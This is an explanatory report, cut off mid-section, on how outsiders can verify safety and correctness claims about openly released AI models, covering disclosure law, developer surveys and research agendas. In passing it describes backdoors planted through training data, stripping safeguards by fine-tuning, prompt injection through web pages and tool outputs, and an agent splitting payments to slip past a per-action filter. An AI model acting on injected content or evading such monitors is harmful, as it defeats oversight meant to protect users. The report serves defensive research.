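# Research agendas for verifying the safety and correctness of openly released AI models

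## What can outsiders check when a model is released openly?

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, run and alter. They usually also publish claims about the model, such as scores on standard tests, an account of how they trained it, and assurances about what it will refuse to do. Outsiders can check some of these claims, and which ones depends largely on what else the developer released. Most of the research on such checks concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

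### What a release can contain

A language model is a large network of calculations whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers. During training, a program feeds text to the network, measures how badly the network predicts each next fragment, and slightly adjusts the weights, repeating this many times. Anyone who has the finished weights and a short program to run them has the model itself, and nobody else can change or withdraw that copy. Outsiders can reach closed models only through a website or a programming interface, and developers retire old versions. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) that nobody can then repeat the findings that relied on those versions.

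The training data are the text and images that the network learned from. Developers usually pretrain the network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), then post-train it on a smaller set of examples and feedback to make it a usable assistant. The training code consists of the programs that clean and select the data and adjust the weights. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training.

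Two further components, evaluation code and evaluation logs, concern testing. Evaluation code sends test questions to the model, extracts the answer from each reply and grades it. An evaluation log records one such run, question by question. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a study of honesty tests, came with its code, the researchers' preregistered plans, a 47-megabyte archive of logs, and checksums (short codes that no longer match if someone alters a file). Several of the models in those logs were closed, so testers can publish logs even if the developer doesn't release the weights.

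### Open-weight and fully open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and evaluation code. People often call both kinds "open source". *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "open-washing" to mean gaining the reputational or legal benefits of that label without releasing what it implies.

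The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the developer to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the data ("data information") detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The code must include any that the developer used for validation and testing. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as something a release might contain, and it does not mention evaluation logs.

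Data information may not include all the data itself. In its answers to common questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative explains that developers must share all the data they legally can and say where to find any other data that is public or for sale, but need only describe data they cannot pass on, such as medical records. A model can therefore be open source under this definition without being fully open in the sense used here. The definition also has no safety requirement; the Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation". When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 and an early Olmo passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

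In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases on 24 items about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and the 14 more open ones averaged 16.07, and every release in the more open group scored higher than every open-weight release. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the availability of data and code determined both a release's group and part of its score.

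### Why safety and correctness depend on the use

Safety here means that a model causes no harm in a stated use or under stated misuse. Correctness means that it does what its documentation claims. Both can be judged only against a specific use, misuse or claim.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing view that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. The paper distinguishes deliberate misuse, unintended harm, and "inappropriate deployments", where someone puts an immature system to work or misunderstands what it can do. One of its examples is speech-to-text software that doctors use to transcribe consultations, which has inserted invented medical treatments into patients' records. The same error in film subtitles would be a nuisance. A developer who publishes weights also gives up control over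 the rest of the system. Most closed models come with content filters, but whoever deploys downloaded weights decides whether to add them.

Correctness also varies with use. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 on a set of mathematics problems and 30.9 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, according to results published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). People would reasonably accept it as a maths tutor but reject it as an encyclopaedia. Performance also depends on the form in which people run the model. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which heavily compressing Llama 3 to fit on cheaper hardware markedly worsened its performance, so a score that is accurate for the published weights may be wrong for the copy on someone's laptop.

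### Three kinds of claim

Developers make claims about a model's test results, its properties, and the process that produced it. Evidence for one kind of claim often does little to support the others.

Outsiders can check an open model's test results. "The model scored 96.2 on this test" is true if somebody ran the test and marked it correctly, and an outsider with the same weights, questions and evaluation code can run it again. *Numbat* (2026) is designed to allow this. Its training software is private, but its weights are public, and anyone can use them with public scoring tools to regenerate the reported scores. Such checks are less reliable for closed models. Miller and colleagues cite researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematics through its website and could neither find out which version they were using nor set how random its answers should be.

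When a developer cannot release a model openly, *Position* (2026) proposes that reviewers check experiment logs and recompute the reported metrics. This would catch a scoring error but offers weaker protection against a made-up log, because the developer writes the log and a checksum shows only that it has not changed since the checksum was computed.

A claim about a property is broader than a claim about a test result. Examples are that the model is good at mathematics in general, that it refuses to help with weapons, or that it contains no backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input). Even a correctly marked test may be poor evidence for such a claim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that facts about training rarely settle questions of capability or safety, and that testing the finished model is more useful. Outsiders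 can write their own tests and keep the questions secret so that no developer can train for them.

Claims about the process concern what the developer did, such as which data it used or excluded and which tests it ran before release. Weights alone reveal little of this. Even weights, data and code together do not prove it, because computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training involves an enormous number of sums, and different chips add long sums in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an outsider who follows a published recipe exactly will still end up with slightly different weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a mismatch whether the developer followed the recipe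 or secretly added the few extra documents that are enough to plant a backdoor.

One project trained a small model, with 1.61 billion parameters, and fixed the order of every operation so that anyone can replay a single step of pretraining on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. No single machine could feasibly replay the whole run, so checking all of it depends on many volunteers each replaying some of the steps.

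The table sets out what each component contributes to checking each kind of claim.

| Released component | Test result: did someone run and mark the test correctly? | Property: does the model have it? | Process: did the developer train and test as described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rerun the test on the same model | Run new tests, retrain, examine the internals | Very little |
| Evaluation code | Rerun the test in the same way | See what the test measures | Compare the test with its description |
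| Evaluation logs | Re-mark the recorded answers | Read the answers behind the score | See a record of the tests, on trust |
| Training data | Search for leaked test questions | Trace a behaviour to a possible source | Compare the data with their description |
| Training code | Nothing directly | Train altered versions to look for causes | Compare the method with its description; rerun parts |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Nothing directly | See when a behaviour appeared | Check that stages plausibly follow one another |

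### Two releases compared

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an entry in the European Open Source AI Index last updated that March, lists what was released. The index is a database supported by the Dutch Research Council. The finished model's weights are on the hosting platform Hugging Face under a modified MIT licence. The index's editors found no weights for the base model (the network before post-training) and no code in the project's GitHub repository. The entry's fields for training data and for a datasheet, a structured description of a dataset, are blank. The release includes a technical report and a model card, the summary document that accompanies most releases.

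Outsiders can put any question they like to Kimi K2.5, and independent evaluators have tested its safety. Outsiders can also rerun the tests reported by its developer, Moonshot, but with evaluation code they have written or borrowed. If their scores differ from Moonshot's, they cannot easily tell whether Moonshot's claim is false or the set-up was different. They have documents about the training process but nothing to check them against. For example, Featherless AI, a company that hosts the model, summarises Moonshot's claim that it continued training an earlier model on about 15 trillion tokens, but outsiders cannot verify that number.

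The model's size is also a practical obstacle. Featherless AI says it has one trillion parameters in total, which alone would take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Most of the models in the research that Miller and colleagues reviewed have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster.

Ai2's Olmo 3, first released in November 2025, has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the released materials, which include the final weights from each stage of training and all the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 also released the exact data mixes used for training and the larger pools they came from, including 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining. The released code covers data processing, pretraining, post-training, evaluation, and the removal of test questions from the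 data. Training logs are also public, but the paper lists no evaluation logs.

With this, an outsider can rerun Ai2's tests using Ai2's own code and search the training data for the test questions. The model's answers also become easier to investigate, and Ai2 says users can trace its reasoning back to the data and training decisions behind it. Outsiders can compare claims about the process at every stage but cannot prove them, for the reason Donaghy and colleagues give. Rerunning everything would also be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

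Even so, Olmo 3 met only 17 of the 24 items in Islam and Zaman's audit. None of the 41 releases met the item on overlap between training data and test questions, which requires more than a few measurements on selected tests. Outsiders can, however, check Olmo 3's training data for overlap themselves.

### What researchers do with weights

If most useful checks needed only a chat window, it would matter less whether developers published weights. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at what researchers actually do. They went through 557 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open-weight models, and found 258 that needed the weights. For comparison they reviewed 203 papers on closed models, of which 137 had used one. (Both pairs of figures count a few papers twice.)

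They sorted the work into eight uses. Five of them are possible only with weights:

- continued pretraining, which extends a model's general knowledge with large amounts of new data;
- compression;
- combining models or parts of models;
- measuring how models run on particular hardware;
- a remainder of other modifications, such as editing single layers.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, and examining a model's internals also mostly require the weights, because closed models allow only limited forms of either. As of June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data unless a user obtained an exception, and it showed little beyond error and accuracy figures during training. OpenAI had halved that data limit during the study. Of the papers that needed weights, 67% involved fine-tuning, 27% involved examining internals, and 27% involved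 compression.

Prompting, the remaining use, does not require access to the weights. Miller and colleagues define it as any probing of a model through its inputs and outputs, which includes benchmarking and most tests of safety, bias and reliability. Researchers did little else with closed models. Only eight of the 137 papers fine-tuned a closed model, and the team found those eight through a separate search.

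Open weights improve much ordinary testing only modestly, mainly by giving testers a fixed version and full control of the settings. They help more with checks that alter the model or look inside it. One paper in the sample located layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that matter for safety and edited them to resist attempts to get round the models' refusals, which would have been impossible through a website.

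The percentages need careful interpretation because Miller and colleagues chose papers by citations and by whether a model's name appeared in the title or abstract. They also left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages don't measure how common prompting is among users of open weights. None of the eight model families came with open pretraining data, so the study doesn't measure how much more researchers can do with a release like Olmo 3.

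## What must developers of open models disclose, and what do they report?

Weights alone reveal little about how a developer trained and tested a model, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes or hands over. The European Union and California already require some disclosure from developers of general-purpose models, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. All three laws place their strictest requirements on the largest models or companies. A developer who publishes the weights of a smaller model has few duties under any of them.

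### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to "providers", the companies and institutions that put a model on the European market. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. Article 53 requires a provider to:

- write technical documentation of the model's training and testing, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators who ask for it;
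- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Only the summary has to be public.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify. An open-weight model can qualify even if its training data and code are not released. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, according to the Act's preamble, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal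 much about that data. An open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about how the model was tested either, but the exemption removes the duty to document testing.

A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations), and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The provider must then meet all the duties above. It must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. Finally, it must report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

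Capable models can fall below that threshold. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and the team trained it on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a quarter of the threshold, although it leaves out post-training and generating synthetic training text. The team reports that this model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use.

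Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a model report before release. It describes how they assessed the model's risks, what their evaluations found, and why they consider the release acceptable. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

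A company that alters someone else's model can also take on duties. It becomes a provider once its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Many people who fine-tune a downloaded model will therefore owe no disclosure.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. When they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for the model and state how much outside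 evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

Under SB 53, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deployment, so publishing weights triggers these duties, as launching a chatbot does. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach for large developers, but gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident to the state.

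The US government also has a voluntary safety review, but little about it is public. In an August opinion piece, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote that the review apparently excluded open-weight models.

If a developer only publishes weights under an open licence and its model falls below the EU threshold, EU law requires a copyright policy and a public training summary, and the Californian and New York laws require nothing. If the model exceeds the EU threshold, the full European duties apply. Above 10²⁶ operations, the developer must also publish at least California's basic transparency report. None of these laws requires developers to publish evaluation code or logs, so outsiders who want to repeat a safety test depend on what developers choose to release.

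### What popular releases report

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, surveyed what developers disclose voluntarily. They used Hugging Face download figures as of 15 October 2025 to find the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took the most-downloaded model from each. An organisation with several popular models contributes only one, so the sample is not quite the ten most popular models. It includes Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Where one document covers several sizes of a model, the survey treats them as one family.

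The researchers also examined image and video models that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. They read the technical reports and model cards for mentions of five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Language model families that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related data curation | Keeping harmful material out of the training data | 6 | 2 |
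| Tamper-resistant training | Making safeguards harder to remove by further training | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | Testing the model after deliberate modification | 1 | 0 |
| Staged deployment | Widening access in steps before publishing the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance methods | Helping others trace copies and altered versions | 0 | 0 |

Even the six mentions of data curation vary greatly in detail. IBM's Granite 3.3 has a dedicated section on it, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have one to three sentences each. Some of the descriptions cover later training stages rather than pretraining, although filtering seems to do most to make a model resist tampering when it is applied during pretraining. Only the gpt-oss family has a tampering evaluation, and OpenAI published a separate paper for it.

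Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" may mean that a developer does not use a safeguard, uses it without saying so, or lacks methods that work. The survey measures only whether a document mentions a safeguard, not how well the safeguard works. It leaves out safeguards that apply equally to closed models, such as the separate content filters that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released. The five categories are narrow. DeepSeek-R1 has no mention in any of them, yet Tse and colleagues cite its peer-reviewed paper as an example of good documentation practice.

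Developers who leave out these details also hold back research. Some experiments found that filtering pretraining data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, while OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say that precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developers filtered and how much computing power they used to do it.

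The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, makes a stronger claim about tamper resistance. In a November 2025 comparison of eight companies, it listed seven that had published weights for at least one model and stated that none of those releases had tamper-resistant safeguards. It mostly cites the models' own Hugging Face pages for this, so it too seems to rely largely on what developers chose to publish.

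A larger review found a similar pattern. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models, PE1 to PE4. They also reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one family met all four and most met none. Casper is an author of both surveys, so they are not fully independent, but the RAND sample is nearly four times as large and extends half a year later.

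### What developers could publish

Tse and colleagues wrote their detailed framework for evaluating open releases jointly for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They recommend that developers modify the model as an attacker might and test the result, because ordinary tests show only the minimum that an attacker could do with it. Developers should also give auditors full access to the weights and compare the model with tools that people can already get, to measure how much risk the release adds. They should repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods or release plan changes materially.

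The framework recommends that developers publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. For models that reason at length before answering, it also recommends that developers state whether their safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. No regulator enforces these recommendations.

There is some sign that companies are changing how they release models. In the survey of ten model families by Casper and colleagues, the documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, Z.AI then opened broader access through a programming interface, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their account relies on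 a statement by Z.AI, whose employees also helped write the framework. Outsiders could partly observe the order of events, but the completed evaluations may still have been weak.

### A detailed case: K2-Horizon

The K2 Team disclosed far more about its K2-Horizon models, released in November 2026, than the law would require for models of their size. It published the weights of all six models, 380 intermediate checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, training logs and 17 code repositories. A long safety chapter in its technical report covers separate tests of the models as chatbots and as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

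The chat evaluation consists of 88 tasks from 65 existing datasets. Every model answered the same prompts, up to 200 per task, for a total of 16,458 answers each. GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model from OpenAI, graded the answers. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 on refusing plainly harmful requests. Its average over all tasks was 0.901, the same as that of its predecessor, K2-V2. K2-V2 was better at resisting attempts to get around its refusals (0.967 against 0.918), but K2-Horizon was less likely to refuse harmless requests (0.800 against 0.637, where higher is better). The team concludes that neither average should be read as showing which model is "safer".

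For the agent evaluation, the team ran each model once on 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded most of the runs by reading everything the agent had done. It rated the harm from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant that the agent had given the attacker usable help. People graded the 20 tasks in which an attacker escalated over several rounds. The largest K2-Horizon model scored below 2 on 58.3% of the malicious tasks, compared with 58.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 65.4% for Kimi K3 and 71.6% for GLM-5.2.

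With only 254 tasks, small differences between these figures mean little. If the tasks were a random sample of possible attacks, a score of 58% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. GLM-5.2's lead is probably real, but the seven-point gap between K2-Horizon and Kimi K3 could be due to chance.

K2-Horizon did worst when the attack was hidden in a web page, file or tool output that the agent had to read. It fully refused in only one of 40 such tasks, and in 25 it gave usable help or did something worse. The team recommends against letting any of the six models work unattended or with broad authority. A developer trying only to advertise its models would be unlikely to publish this, so the chapter is more credible, though its numbers could still be wrong.

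The team also points out that a good safety score may be misleading. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the largest one on the malicious tasks, at 59.1%, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 86.0% for the largest. Its higher safety score may be partly due to failure to operate the tools. Readers could not have noticed this if the team had published only the safety scores.

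### What outsiders still cannot confirm

Anyone with enough hardware can rerun K2-Horizon on the public prompts. Reproducing the scores is harder because both grading models are closed, and OpenAI can change or withdraw them. The chapter does not compare their grades with those of human reviewers. Outsiders could settle many doubts by reading the original answers, but the team's list of released materials includes no logs from the safety tests. Outsiders also cannot rerun one supplementary test, on knowledge about leaders in the United Arab Emirates, because its questions come from a private database. Keeping those questions private makes it less likely that the model saw them in training.

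It is also difficult to rule out that training taught the models to handle these particular tests. Many of the prompts come from public datasets, some dating from 2019. Outsiders can search the released pretraining data for these prompts. But for the later stages, where developers usually teach a model what to refuse, the team released programs for regenerating the data instead of the data itself. Running those programs again may produce different text, so searching it would not show exactly what the models were trained on.

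Outsiders cannot tell from the release whether the team ran other safety tests and left them out. According to the chapter, no attacker adapted to the model's defences during the tests, so K2-Horizon would probably score worse against a determined person. The chapter reports no tampering evaluation, even though anyone can download and retrain these models. It also excludes deception, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Help with such weapons is among the catastrophic risks that California requires the largest developers to assess, and outsiders studying it here would have no reported results to start from.

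## What do the published research agendas propose?

Since 2020, several groups of researchers have published plans for making AI models safer and developers' claims easier to check. The plans differ on whether the main problem is unsupported promises, careless deployment, deliberate modification of models, or releasing weights before anyone has shown that doing so is safe.

### Claims that others can check

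The idea that developers should make checkable statements goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020). Its 59 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the work began with a workshop in April 2019. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company kept to them. The paper contrasted this with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions to keep them safe, not on manufacturers' publicity.

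They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof. "We take safety seriously" would fail it, while "an outside team tested this model for a month before release" would meet it. They made ten recommendations, in three groups:

- **Institutions:** outside auditing, exercises in which testers act as attackers, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing of information about incidents.
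- **Software:** records of how developers built and used a system, research into how models work internally, and tools that protect private data.
- **Hardware:** security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics.

Much of this was designed for companies that keep their systems private. For example, auditors would get privileged access to confidential material. Open weights make some of that material public, but the recommendation on computing power still matters for open models, because a university that can download Kimi K2.5 can't check much without a machine large enough to run it.

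Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that they were unsure which claims most needed verification. They also warned that research into models' internals could create unjustified trust if it produced clear but inaccurate explanations of what the model was doing.

### Safety as a property of systems

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. Its results fed into the French government's AI Action Summit the following February. In the proceedings, François and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system and its use, and argue that someone must decide whose safety counts. Car standards, for example, can protect only the driver or also pedestrians, and a larger car may appeal to its buyer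 while endangering everyone else on the road.

The participants chose five directions for research:

1. how the people affected by AI can take part in designing and testing safety measures;
2. better content filters, the separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out;
3. open safety tools, and a map of which ones are missing;
4. the risks of agents;
5. harms that existing lists of AI risks leave out.

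The survey of content filters found large gaps in language coverage. Of the 20 filters and filtering tools it compared, 13 handled only English. Earlier research had found that Perspective, a Google service for detecting abusive comments, rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Without a shared, open way of evaluating filters, developers have to find such problems through their own tests. The participants also found no open benchmark for child safety. Laws against possessing abuse images make the data needed for such work hard to share.

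Agents pose a different problem, because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that is allowed to check balances, save payment templates and schedule payments. A single transfer of $30,000 would trigger a warning, so the agent schedules three of $9,999 at three in the morning. A filter that judges each action separately would miss this, so the researchers suggest a second model that watches the whole sequence.

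The convening focused on unintended harm and misuse by people with little skill. It left backdoors, poisoned training data and attacks by experts for separate work. It did not investigate failures caused by deploying a system too early, such as faulty translations in asylum cases, but listed them as a priority for further research.

### Sixteen problems specific to open weights

Casper and colleagues start from the attackers that the convening mostly set aside. Their agenda lists 16 open problems, grouped by stage of a model's life. The table gives one question from each group.

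| Group | Number of problems | One of the questions | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | 3 | Can a model learn dangerous abilities from harmless text? | Models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that it looks up? | A model trained to be ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper |
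| Tampering evaluations | 4 | How can testers evaluate thousands of models? | Models vary in design, new ones appear constantly, and modifying each one for a test is expensive |
| Staged deployment | 3 | If a developer keeps part of a model on its own server, can users reconstruct that part? | Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and researchers know little about larger ones |
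| Provenance | 3 | Can an identifying mark in a model survive later changes? | Fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make current marks undetectable |

Progress on tamper-resistant training shows why independent evaluation matters. Researchers often report that their methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked such methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can process many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues regard the whole approach as vulnerable. Filtering the training data looks more promising. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), a talk about the agenda, Casper said that removing material on biological hazards had made a model about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods applied after pretraining had.

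The agenda includes only machine learning techniques that apply to open weights and that users cannot trivially switch off. This excludes content filters, ordinary safety training, and rigorous tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It also excludes non-technical measures such as documentation, incident reporting and checks on users' identity. Casper and colleagues say that these may matter just as much. The excluded methods include much of what outsiders need to check a developer's published results.

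### Releasing models in stages

Staged deployment lets a developer look for problems while the developer can still change its plans. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

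The simplest early stage is a trial with a small group. A developer can also let users fine-tune the model through a programming interface. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this as a step towards open release would usually leave the users' data unrestricted, in order to observe realistic misuse. The more technical options have serious drawbacks:

- **Splitting the model** between the user's device and the developer's server slows it down, because the two must communicate for every fragment of text.
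- **Locking the model to approved hardware** requires specialised chips that smaller developers may be unable to afford.
- **Homomorphic encryption**, which allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while even small popular language models have billions.

A trial stage is also better at revealing accidental harm than planned attacks, because an attacker who expects the weights to be published next month can wait until then.

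In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, go further, proposing that some models stop at an earlier stage. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could still be public. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for working with the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

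Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology. One possible format is a safety case, in which a developer states precise safety claims, gives evidence for them, and explains why the evidence is sufficient.

Özcan and colleagues' best argument is that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They contrast Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4, which the company had flagged as a possible aid to building weapons of mass destruction, with an open DeepSeek model that scored higher on general benchmarks two months later. They concede that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so the example shows that companies decide separately, but not that the DeepSeek model was equally dangerous.

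Agreeing on thresholds would be hard. The paper describes two American reports on AI and biological weapons, from RAND and the National Academies, which both found that AI could not yet automate the creation of such a weapon. But the reports covered different kinds of system and conveyed very different levels of urgency. Officials might set a stricter or looser threshold depending on which report they relied on.

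Tiered release could also make models harder to verify. Outsiders need the training data and code for many of their checks, but Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing these with the weights helps attackers. A sandbox rules out some of the research that Miller and colleagues found to depend on downloadable weights. Vetted access would preserve more of that research, provided the vetters did not exclude critics.

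### Model-level and system-level safety

François et al. and Casper et al. disagree partly because they have different users in mind. A hospital that downloads a model wants it to work safely and will keep a useful filter switched on, so the surrounding system matters to it at least as much as the weights. Someone who wants to produce abuse images will remove the filter, leaving only whatever protection the developer built into the model.

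One argument for putting attackers first is that people already use open models to do harm. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that were openly labelled as having their safeguards removed. He also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against online child abuse material, which found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them privately, without moderation. The count measures how common it is to remove safeguards, not how often people then do harm. The foundation's finding is more direct evidence, but it concerns image generators, not language models. Another argument is that nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who underestimates attackers cannot correct the mistake later.

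The case for putting deployment first is that tamper resistance would not help a patient whose records contain an invented treatment, or an asylum seeker whose statement was mistranslated. Neither person chose to use the model, and they may never find out what went wrong. François and colleagues say that careless use, premature deployment and well-meaning developers account for many of today's most pressing risks. This view also suits developers of open models, some of whom took part in the convening, because it places more of the responsibility on whoever deploys the model.

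Neither group compares the two kinds of harm. The incident sharing that Brundage and colleagues recommended would help, but incidents involving downloaded models are particularly hard to count because nobody can centrally monitor how the models are used.

The choice of emphasis also changes what outsiders have to verify. They can test published weights once and apply the result to every identical copy, although a modified copy may behave differently. They have to check system-level safety separately for each use and language, and they may have no access to the software that a hospital runs.

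### Open evaluations and the neglect of correctness

Casper and colleagues make the clearest request for openness beyond weights, asking developers to open their evaluations and report how they manage risk. They also criticise some major developers for putting legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. François and colleagues ask for standard documentation and open evaluation of content filters. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for releasing Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, but they rely more on official testing than on publication. RAND's later framework, like Casper's agenda, focuses on risks specific to open weights.

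None of these agendas treats correctness as a separate research problem. The ten recommendations of 2020 focus on safety, security, fairness and privacy, although academics could use publicly funded computing power to check other claims. The convening covered a few filters that detect invented facts, but its five directions do not include checking whether a model is as accurate as its developer says. The 16 problems exclude ordinary testing, and the proposed release tiers depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how reliable it is.

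The transcription software that François and colleagues cite caused a safety problem because it was inaccurate. A hospital choosing such software needs to know how often it invents things, and neither tamper-resistant weights nor a staged release would provide that information. It is still reasonable to give priority to preventing misuse, because an inflated mathematics score is usually less harmful than help with a weapon, and researchers who want to make open models safer have limited time and money.

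## Can outsiders reproduce the reported test scores?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can rerun its developer's tests, but people testing the same weights often get very different scores. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which collects such disagreements, lists two scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that are 14.9 percentage points apart. Meta's own score for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, differs by about 18.5 points from the score on a public leaderboard. Small differences in how people run a test can produce gaps this large, even when nobody cheats.

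### What has to match

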